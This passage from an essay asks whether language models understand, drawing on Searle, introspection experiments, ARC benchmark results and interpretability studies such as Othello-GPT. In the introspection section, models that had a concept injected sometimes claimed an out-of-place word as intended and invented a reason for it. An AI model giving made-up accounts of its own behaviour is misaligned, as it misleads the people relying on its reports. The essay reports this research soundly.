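We may also learn about consciousness by studying its mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions work on anaesthesia which suggests that people lose consciousness when the flow of information between regions of the cortex breaks down. If consciousness depends on how information flows, a machine might have it, which would favour functionalism. If it depends on the biology of neurons, Searle's view looks better. The evidence doesn't decide between these yet, partly because an anaesthetic changes both the chemistry of neurons and the flow of information.

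Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, is of the first kind. On this theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously in the brain at once. Something becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to all of them, so that a person can report it, remember it and use it to decide what to do.

Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) apply this idea to language models in a paper whose title states their conclusion, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Such a result would divide a model's internal states into those it can put into words and those it can't, much as Searle divided states that can become conscious from deeply unconscious ones. To count as a workspace, the first group must do more than supply words. If a researcher replaced the state for "France" with the one for "China", the model's answers about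 the capital, the currency and the language should all change.

Even a perfect example of a workspace would not satisfy Horgan. Block later distinguished access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like for the person having it. A workspace provides access by definition. Whether it also produces experience depends on whether workspace theory is true of brains and carries over to machines. Finding a workspace in a language model can't establish either.

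### Inserting a thought and asking about it

A model's reports about itself would be better evidence if we knew independently what was going on inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, achieved this by inserting a known concept into a model's internal activity. He recorded the model's activity when it was asked about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a vector that roughly stood for bread. He then told the model that he might insert a thought, added the vector to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything and, if so, what the thought was about.

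Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. That is well above chance, since a guess would hardly ever be right, and the model almost never claimed to notice a thought when he had inserted nothing. It also sometimes reported the thought before writing anything related to it, so in those cases it can't have inferred the thought from its own text.

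In another experiment he wrote an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called the word an accident. But if he had also inserted the matching concept into their internal activity before the word appeared, they were more likely to say they had meant it, and sometimes invented a reason. This suggests that a model's answer depends partly on its earlier internal activity and not only on the text.

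The ability was narrow and unreliable. Even Opus 4.1 missed most of the inserted thoughts, and when Lindsey made the vectors too strong, models became confused and produced nonsense. Inserting a vector is also unlike anything that happens to a model in ordinary use, so the models may have some mechanism for detecting unusual activity and little else that counts as introspection. Models often added details about how the thought felt, which the experiment couldn't check. Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown that models have experiences.

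His findings do count against the claim that everything a model writes about its own states merely repeats what people have written about theirs. But they give Searle no reason to change his mind. The man in the room could carry out the same experiment by adding a few thousand numbers to the ones on his scratch paper and continuing his multiplication. Many centuries later, he would hand out a note in Chinese about a thought of bread that had just appeared, without knowing that his work had anything to do with bread.

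## What language models' successes and failures show

Most people judge language models by what the models get right and wrong, rather than by inserting thoughts into them. One person points to an exam that a model passed, another to a riddle that it failed, and each thinks the example settles whether the model understands.

Many of the more careful tests use puzzles like those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the French computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019. Knowing a lot of facts helps very little in solving them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "recolour every shape that lies inside a box", and then apply it to a new grid.

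### Right answers without understanding

A model that solves an ARC puzzle may have seen it before, because the internet text in its training data includes many published tests and their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it can be accidental. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, note that developers reportedly trained OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on public puzzles from the first version of ARC. A model that only recalled the answers would be a small version of Block's lookup machine. To rule out recall, testers keep some puzzles secret or write new ones.

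New puzzles don't rule out shortcuts. Suppose the rule is to recolour the largest shape, but in every example the largest shape is also on the left. A solver that recolours whatever is on the left will be right until the largest shape appears somewhere else. To guard against this, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right on average, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

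If a model had the same 63.5% chance on every grid, it would get all ten right on about 1% of puzzles, since $0.635^{10}\approx 0.01$. If it either found the rule or didn't, and never made mistakes in applying it, it would get all ten right on 63.5%. The real figure lies between these, so the models probably found the right rule for some puzzles and only part of it for others. Some of the failures must also be mistakes in applying the rule, because a single wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models whose weights are public, which are not the strongest.

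The format of a question can also make a model look more capable than it is. In one of Beger and colleagues' tests, a model gets five pairs of grids and has to identify which ones follow a rule. About 71% of the pairs don't, so a program that always answered "no" would get all five right 16% of the time on their new puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all five right 19% of the time and MiniMax M2.5 14%, which is little evidence that either could tell which pairs followed the rule.

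### Competence and performance

A fluent English speaker who garbles a sentence when she is tired still knows English. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker is able to do, from performance, what she does on a particular occasion. Tests measure performance, so they can make a system's competence look better or worse than it is.

The third version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, produced clear examples of both errors. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game using a harness hand-built for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The first score was a false success, because much of the competence belonged to the people who built the harness.

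In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI complains that the official harness made GPT-5.6 Sol look less capable than it was. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest moves when the record of the game grew too long. After OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

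OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but Chollet, who co-founded the organisation that runs the benchmark, largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he thinks a harness must not contain knowledge about the benchmark, but that testers may use general settings available to every customer.

This makes some earlier diagnoses less certain. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the two models often identified what a single action did but failed to turn it into a general rule, and sometimes won a level without learning the game. Poor memory may explain part of what looks like a lack of explanatory grasp, because a player who keeps losing her earlier reasoning will also fail to build general rules.

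### From below 1% to 99.9%

Scores on these benchmarks have risen very quickly. ARC-AGI-2 has harder grid puzzles than the original. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The two figures come from different kinds of entrant, so the comparison is rough.

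When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1%. This partly reflects a severe scoring rule. If a good human player finishes a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$\min\left(1,\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right)$$

A model that finished every level but took twice as many actions as the human would score 25%. A model can therefore score low despite finishing many levels, though the models at launch mostly failed.

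In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* remarked that the best model's score on ARC-AGI-3 looked very high compared with other models' scores and very low compared with people's, and asked whether such results would become unimportant once models had better memory. By September, that had more or less happened. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the new model's results on two harnesses, published on the same day. With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and its best score was 62.7%. The other harness also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long games, and Astra's best score with it was 99.9%.

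| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Someone who saw only the left-hand column might conclude that Astra still struggles with unfamiliar games, while someone who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that it has mastered them. Both columns use the same weights, so these conclusions are about different systems built around one model.

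The right-hand column is probably the better guide to Astra's competence. The harness preserves the model's own earlier work and adds no knowledge of the games, unlike the hand-built harness that helped Opus 4.6. A person who understood a game would also play it badly if someone wiped her memory after every move and left her only brief notes. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks that a truly general AI should be able to succeed with the standard harness, and the left-hand column shows how much Astra depends on keeping its reasoning.

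Comparing scores from different harnesses leads to mistakes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the press, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. That is still eight times Sol's score, only two months later.

Keeping the games secret doesn't stop developers from training a model on similar ones. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record, but on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles made by Guanghan Ning, it roughly tied with two other models. In a Witness game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used. Astra may also have been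 trained on similar puzzles, since it too came out after the format was public.

Practice is compatible with understanding, since people who understand chess have usually played a lot of it. But practice makes a high score weaker evidence of how well a model will do in an unfamiliar domain.

### Defining a concept and then misusing it

GPT-4o explained clearly and correctly what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. It then agreed, when asked, that its line didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) named such cases after the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

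The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples, to produce an example that met certain conditions, and to edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The models failed 40% of the time at producing examples and equally often at editing. They were wrong in about 28% of recognition cases, which the paper reports as a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is equivalent to guessing.

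Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong and write bad haiku. A few well-chosen questions, which they call a keystone, can therefore show whether a person has the concept. If models go wrong in ways no human does, correct answers to the same questions don't show that a model has it.

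Some students can recite the definition of inflation but can't apply it, which is a problem for this argument. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post, objects that students memorise definitions all the time and that the researchers tested no human comparison group. The objection is right that reciting a definition is a poor test of understanding, even for people. But it doesn't explain away the models' failures, and the post's author doubts that people would fail as often. The post also halves all the failure rates to undo the paper's scaling, although the paper says that it scaled only the recognition rates.

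Another of the paper's tests doesn't require comparing models with humans. The researchers had a model produce an example of a concept, or something that wasn't one, and later asked the same model whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, which is a defect by any standard because at least one of the two answers must be wrong. The rate was less than 2% for o3-mini, which reasons before it answers. But in a broader test with questions the models wrote themselves, o3-mini still disagreed with its own answers about a third of the time, so reasoning didn't remove the problem.

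Beger and colleagues applied the idea to newer models and to ARC puzzles. They asked models to use each puzzle's rule in five ways: write a program that carries it out, say which pairs of grids follow it, invent a new pair, repair a broken pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting one. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the public puzzles in the ordinary way. These three models and two others passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, the figure fell to between 1% and 8%.

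Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a solver with an 85% chance of passing each of five separate tests would pass all five only 44% of the time. Each test also began in a fresh conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again and might succeed on one test and fail on the next. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

Beger and colleagues checked how much of the failure was inconsistency of this kind. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and tested it again. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while repeating one test five times did so in 20.2%. The gap between knowing a rule in one form and using it in another seems real, but in this sample, repeating the same test would have exposed most of the failures.

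They also found that when a model's program was correct but one of its other answers was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. They call this direct evidence of a Potemkin-like failure. The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an answer that breaks the rule will naturally conflict with a program that follows it. But it does rule out the possibility that the model was consistently applying a different rule.

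These results show that leading models from early 2026 still had the weakness. They don't show how strong the weakness was at the models' best settings, since most of the models ran at low reasoning effort. Beger and colleagues also didn't test Astra.

### Altered problems and long ones

Changing a familiar problem slightly can also expose memorised answers. Beger and colleagues cite GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which a program varies the details. Models often solved one version of a problem but failed another that required the same mathematics. Someone who can solve a problem about Ana's apples should still be able to solve it when the name and the fruit change.

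*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) makes a much larger change by altering the laws of physics. In one of its experiments, quantities in four very different domains all decay at the same rate. Three leading models had five attempts each to discover the law and apply it, and none of the 15 attempts passed every stage. Typically, a model described the decay correctly but then calculated the answer with an ordinary physics formula.

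Fifteen attempts is a very small sample, and an attempt failed if any stage did, but the type of mistake is still informative. These models could state an unfamiliar principle but reverted to familiar patterns when they had to use it. A physics student might well make the same mistake, and we would say she understood the new law only partly.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a much-discussed paper by Apple researchers, tested early reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on puzzles made longer rather than stranger. Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, quotes its claim that the models "face a complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities". One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

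With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 13 need 8,191. Suppose a solver understands the method perfectly but makes a slip in one move out of a thousand. Its chance of a flawless solution is

$$0.999^{\,2^n-1}$$

That comes to about 88% for 7 disks, 36% for 10, and 0.03% for 13. Accuracy collapses even though the solver's understanding is the same throughout. Critics also pointed out that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models could only fail them.

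Slips don't explain why, as the Apple researchers found, the models reasoned less beyond a certain difficulty even though they had room to reason more. But a person told to write out 8,191 moves by hand might do the same. Willison thought the paper looked like a more thorough version of the many trick questions that expose failings in language models.

The results provide little evidence about systems that can use tools. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote a solver for a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards as it encountered them, and checked its predictions against what happened. A short program can also list the moves for the Tower of Hanoi with any number of disks. Writing out thousands of moves without a program is a separate task, which mostly tests whether Astra can sustain a long output.

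### Keeping track of what others believe

Psychologists say that someone has a theory of mind if she can keep track of what other people believe and want. In a standard test for children, a character puts something in one place and leaves, and somebody else moves it. A child who understands that beliefs can be false says the character will look for it in the old place.

Keller and Eisenmann review attempts to give language models such tests. Strachan and others found in 2024 that GPT-4 did as well as people on false-belief stories and better at recognising irony. The stories were old and probably in its training data. Kosinski used forty new stories, written by an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Chen and others wrote another new set and found that GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points lower than people.

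Tomer Ullman altered the stories instead. In one original story, a character finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn, and she believes the label. In Ullman's version the bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often solved the original but still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate in the altered version. It seems to have responded to the story's familiar structure and ignored the detail that changed the answer.

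Pi and others replied in 2025 that many of these mistakes come from misunderstanding the bag rather than the person's beliefs. A model that has learned only from text may not infer that a person can see into a transparent bag, and many of the errors disappeared when the prompt spelled this out. If they are right, models may still be able to represent beliefs, but they have a weak grasp of the word "transparent", which is also a failure of understanding.

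GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, so their failures are poor evidence about models from 2026. Repeating Ullman's tests wouldn't settle the matter, because his altered stories have been public since 2023 and a newer model may have learned them too. Testers would have to alter the stories again in ways that nobody has published.

### Why no score could change Searle's mind

Tests like these give the most evidence about competent use and explanatory grasp. Astra won games whose rules it had to discover, usually in fewer moves than the typical human player, and it is hard to see how it could have done that without some grasp of the rules. ARC Prize says that the games are small and fully predictable, unlike most of the real world, and that it isn't claiming Astra is a general intelligence. The evidence for representation is less direct, because a tester who sees only the answers can't tell which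 internal states produced them. None of the scores bears on whether a model feels that it understands.

Searle's Chinese room argument does not depend on how well language models perform. It already assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so a perfect test score would not refute it. Models' failures don't support his conclusion either. If their mistakes were evidence that programs can't understand, the disappearance of those mistakes would be evidence against him, and he denied that any behaviour could count against his view.

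Rapaport sets out three claims that can't all be true: whatever passes the Turing test can think, current language models pass it, and current language models don't think. Searle rejects the first. People who cite Potemkin failures or popcorn bags usually reject the second. The two arguments are hard to combine, because citing these failures treats behaviour as evidence about thinking, and Searle denies that it is.

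Critics object that Searle has made his claim untestable. He could answer that theorems are untestable too, since no experiment could reveal a largest prime number, and that this is not a flaw in Euclid's proof. His answer is fair if he claims only that running a program can never be sufficient for understanding, which he regarded as a truth of logic. We should then judge the claim by its premises, and the premise about syntax is seriously disputed.

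The objection is stronger against the claim that a particular machine doesn't understand. That claim doesn't follow from Searle's argument, since he allowed that a computer might have mental powers for some reason other than its program. The claim is about a physical object, so there ought to be evidence for or against it. But Searle excluded everything the machine does as evidence, and never said what else to look for except whatever causal powers brains have.

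His position also leaves out most of the reasons people have for asking. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that we ask whether someone understands in order to predict how they will handle new cases, for example when we want a reliable diagnostician. A perfect exam score doesn't guarantee reliability, and Rapaport notes that models that pass medical exams don't necessarily give good medical advice. A hospital choosing between two systems would benefit from knowing that one of them changes its diagnosis when a patient describes the same symptoms in different words, but being told that neither understands in Searle's sense wouldn't help it choose.

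## What researchers find inside the models

In Searle's description, the man in the room exchanges Chinese characters for others, and nothing in his rulebook stands for a hamburger or a restaurant. Some sceptics think language models are much the same. On the view Beckmann and Queloz call deflationary, a model continues "The best pet is a" with "dog" only because "dog" often came next in its training text. That view would be false if researchers found states between the input and the output that stood for things in the world and helped produce the answers. Language models would then differ from the room Searle described and from Block's lookup machine, but this wouldn't settle whether they understood anything.

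The search for such states belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers in this field have an advantage over brain scientists because they can record every number in a model, change any of them, and run the same calculation again.

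### A board game without a board

The best-known experiment uses the game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Since a disc can change colour many times, a list of moves shows which squares are full but not the colour of the disc on each.

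In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The researchers gave it no rules and no indication that the tokens stood for squares. They trained it only to predict the next token, but on new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

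To check whether the model had memorised games, the researchers trained it again without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate on new games rose only to 0.02%. Memorisation can't explain that result, but rules of thumb about which squares tend to become available might.

The researchers then used a probe to look for the board. They ran many games through the model and recorded the 512 numbers that one layer produced after each move. They paired each record with the true state of a square (black, white or empty), which an ordinary program can work out from the moves. They trained a classifier, the probe, to predict the state from the 512 numbers and tested it on records it had not seen. If the probe does well, the numbers contain information about the square.

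A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% on a network with random weights. A more complex kind of probe, a small neural network, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the random network.

This doesn't yet show that the model represents the board. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, a complex probe might compute the board itself from whatever record of the moves the model keeps. The model could also contain the information without using it.

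Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed the first doubt. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. The model coded discs as "mine" and "yours", so a state that meant "black" on one turn meant "white" on the next, and no fixed set of weights could read the colour from it. A linear probe can do little more than add, so it is very unlikely to have computed all the trapped discs itself.

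Only an intervention could remove the second doubt. Li and colleagues took an unfinished game and changed the model's internal activity until the probe's output showed one disc as the other colour. They then let the model finish its calculation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the model's eight most probable moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal moves were missing.

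Without the change, the model made an average of 2.68 such errors, because it was still predicting moves for the real board. With the change, it made 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game could reach, so the model can't have learned its predictions for those positions from examples. In those cases, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler change. If $x$ is the model's activity and $v$ is the direction that their probe had found for "mine", they replaced $x$ with

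$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. This turned the opponent's disc into the player's own as far as the model's predictions were concerned, and errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10.

They also worked out part of how the model builds its board. Attention heads move information between tokens, and some in the first layer copy forward which squares players have used. This information is enough to identify the empty squares with 98.9% accuracy. Other heads attend only to the current player's moves, or only to the opponent's.

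Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that all seven developed similar internal representations of the board. This makes it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one small network. But these models learned Othello from lists of moves, and the game has only 64 squares, no hidden information and no chance events, while ordinary text describes a much messier world.

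### Maps of places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark looked for something similar in models trained on ordinary text. They gave place names to Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights, recorded the activity at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same with the dates of historical figures and events. The probes could predict both locations and dates, even when the researchers changed the wording around the names. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports similar information in the vectors that current models produce for whole texts.

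It is tempting to conclude that the models contain a map of the world. But a name can give away a good deal about a place. Someone who has never heard of a town may still guess roughly where it is if its name begins with "San" or ends in "-grad". Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe's score $R$ with a floor $F$, the score that a simple program gets from the input text alone, and a ceiling $C$, the best possible score. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

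$$U=\frac{R-F}{C-F}$$

The Othello result passes this test. A program that knows who placed each disc but ignores every later change of colour correctly identifies 80% of the squares as black, white or empty. The original linear probe was right on only 74%, so it gave no evidence of an internal board. The "mine or yours" probe reached 99%, compared with a baseline of 81%, and Garg calculates that it recovered 92% of the gap.

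The results for places are more mixed. A program that only counts short strings of letters in the names explains 61% of the variation in coordinates across the world and 46% within the United States. The published probes explain 63% to 77% of the remaining variation, so they detect more than spelling. For places within New York City, letter counts explain 33% of the variation, while the probes explain 22% for the smallest model and 36% for the largest. The New York results are not evidence that the models have a map of the city, because borough names and street numbers in the input could account for everything the probes found.

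Other researchers have asked where the information comes from. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) finds part of it in older word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The names of places further south have vectors closer to those of words like "madagascar" and "dengue". According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), how often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are. The paper proves that this is enough to produce a map-like arrangement in simple word models, and finds that the predictions also hold in larger models. The months of the year form a circle for a similar reason.

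These findings explain how a model could get a map from text, but they don't show that the result isn't a map. An archaeologist could estimate where lost towns stood by counting how often old letters mention them together. Her map would still be about the towns, and she could be wrong about where they were. Whether the model uses its map matters more, and a probe can't show that.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-7B with problems about positions and directions. Probes explained at most 37% to 40% of the variation in the spatial facts. When the researchers replaced activity in the middle layers with activity from a different spatial arrangement, the model's answers shifted towards that arrangement, so the model uses some of this information. But it used very different features for different types of spatial problem. The model seems to have several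 partial maps, whereas a person with a good mental map of a town uses the same map to give directions and to say which of two shops is further north.

### Following a calculation

A probe can detect only what the researcher thought to look for. Another approach starts from the model's activity, but individual neurons are hard to interpret because each may help represent dozens of unrelated things. To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very large set. They then check which inputs activate each feature.

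Researchers at Anthropic found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, it replied that it was the bridge. The feature clearly affects what the model writes, but such a large increase is too crude a test to show what the feature contributes to an ordinary correct answer.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a better test with a two-step geography question. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a person first thinks of Texas and then of Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas before it answered, although the question didn't mention Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" would have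 had no middle step to replace.

Claude seems to add numbers differently from the way people learn at school. According to Beckmann and Queloz, when Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the total at roughly 92, another computes the last digit, 5, and a third computes the last two digits, 95. These mechanisms run in parallel, and the model combines their results to produce the answer.

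The clearest case of a general method is the tiny network that Beckmann and Queloz describe learning to add on a loop of 113 numbers. It treats each number as an angle on a circle, so adding two numbers means adding two rotations, and going past the end of the loop takes care of itself. To add $a$ and $b$, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score that amounts to

$$s(c)=\sum_{k}\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}$$

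where $k$ is how many times faster one circle turns than the slowest possible one. Take 55 + 71, which is 126 and so wraps round to 13. The answer 13 gets a full 1 from every circle. With $k=1$, though, 12 gets 0.998, which is hardly different. With $k=28$, 12 gets only 0.01, but now 17 gets 0.998. The network adds the scores from five circles, and only the right answer does well on all of them.

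The network first memorised the answers to its examples, and it needed about 10,000 passes through them before it got nearly all the new sums right. Researchers switched off the parts that carry out the general method, and then everything except those parts. This let them see the method form alongside the memorised answers and then replace them.

Nobody has explained a large language model's behaviour this completely. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that language models contain circuits for multi-step reasoning, but that these methods are still far from explaining everything the models do.

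### Good predictions from poor models of the world

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied a model that gave good taxi directions in New York but had no coherent map of the streets. A driver with a proper map knows that the same turns are available from a corner whichever route she took to reach it. The model's directions implied streets that didn't fit together in this way, so its success on ordinary journeys was poor evidence that it had learned the layout of the city.

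*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether a model that predicts well in one task will use the underlying facts in another. Models trained on the paths of planets predicted orbits well without recovering the law of gravity that produces them. Models trained on Othello learned to choose legal moves nearly always, but when they were then trained on new tasks, they didn't rely on the board.

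This is compatible with the intervention experiments, which show that Othello-GPT uses a board state to choose its moves. The later tests show that models trained on Othello don't readily use a board for anything else. A person who understood the position could also count the black discs or say who was ahead, without having to learn the board again. The extra training may partly explain the result, since it favours whatever pattern reduces the error fastest, even when a better one is available. Still, what these models have learned seems much narrower than a player's grasp of the game.

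Othello-GPT doesn't always depend on its internal board, even to choose moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it sometimes identified the legal moves correctly in a layer before the one where its board was complete. This happened more often towards the end, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves and a rough rule may be enough. Changing the board late in the game still usually changed the predicted moves as expected, so the model seems to use the board and simpler rules at the same time.

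Beckmann and Queloz think this is typical, and call language models a "motley mix of mechanisms". Othello-GPT, for instance, also has neurons that track how far the game has gone and make the model more likely to choose edge squares later on. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to the word "sport" and raises the scores for many sports, while another responds to the name and raises the score for basketball.

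Some models have a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but it can conflict with other mechanisms that respond to whether the argument's statements sound plausible. These models are therefore less likely to accept a valid argument in which apples are institutions than one in which apples are fruits.

Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that this mixture is partly visible in the weights. They removed parts of a model that mattered only for particular inputs and kept those that mattered for many. The model lost much of its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given.

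The structures that Beckmann and Queloz count as understanding run alongside shallow shortcuts, which sometimes prevail. A correct answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it. They add that people use shortcuts too, but can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. That may be a little generous, since people accept bad arguments more readily when they like the conclusion.

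### Does tracking something amount to understanding it?

A model doesn't necessarily understand something just because it has an internal state that tracks that thing, uses the state to produce answers, and answers differently when somebody changes the state. A toilet cistern has a state like this, though nobody thinks the cistern understands water. Its float tracks the water level and shuts the valve when the cistern is full. Pushing the float down lets water in, and if the float sticks, it misrepresents the level.

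Othello-GPT does much more than the float. It tracks 64 squares that change together according to rules, and it responds correctly to boards that can't occur in a real game. This is strong evidence of representation and some evidence that the model grasps what makes a move legal. But Li and colleagues didn't train it to win, so the evidence doesn't suggest that it grasps the point of the game. None of the evidence bears on whether the model has any experience of understanding.

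A state looks less like the float when the system can use it for many purposes and connect it with other states. If the features for Texas helped a model only with questions about state capitals, they would be fairly weak evidence that it understood anything about Texas. The evidence would be much stronger if the same features also helped it plan a drive from Dallas to Houston, explain a joke about cowboy hats, and notice a mistake in a history essay. The results on new tasks matter because they suggest that a model can have an accurate internal state and still make little use of it outside the task it was trained on.

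### Who supplies the meaning?

A defender of Searle can accept all these experiments and still say that the researchers supplied the meaning. They chose the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" and trained the probe to match them. The model received only 60 arbitrary tokens. Its internal states would fit 64 lamps just as well, if the lamps turned red, green or off by the same rules. Even the 20 million random games were generated by a computer, without a real board. On this view, the Othello board exists only in the researchers' interpretation, as Searle said of the information in his Chinese symbols.

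The defender is right that nothing in Othello-GPT ties its states to boards rather than lamps. But the labels can't explain why the interventions work. Researchers who change one square in Othello-GPT can predict its new moves, even on a board that legal play can't produce. Nobody can predict what Searle's wall will do next by labelling its molecules. So the model contains parts that are related as the squares of an Othello board are, whatever anyone calls them.

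The defender can reply that structure isn't meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the internal state that carries information, from its content, what that state represents. Interventions can identify a vehicle and show what it does. To say what it represents, we also need a theory of what gives a state its content, and philosophers disagree about that.

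The choice of a theory of content matters most in cases like Othello-GPT, which learned from sequences with no connection to any physical board. A language model's features for Texas, by contrast, have a causal history that leads back to Texas. If such a history can give features content, they are about Texas regardless of how the researcher who found them interprets them. But if content requires a brain's causal powers, as Searle believed, no experiment on a model's activity could detect it.

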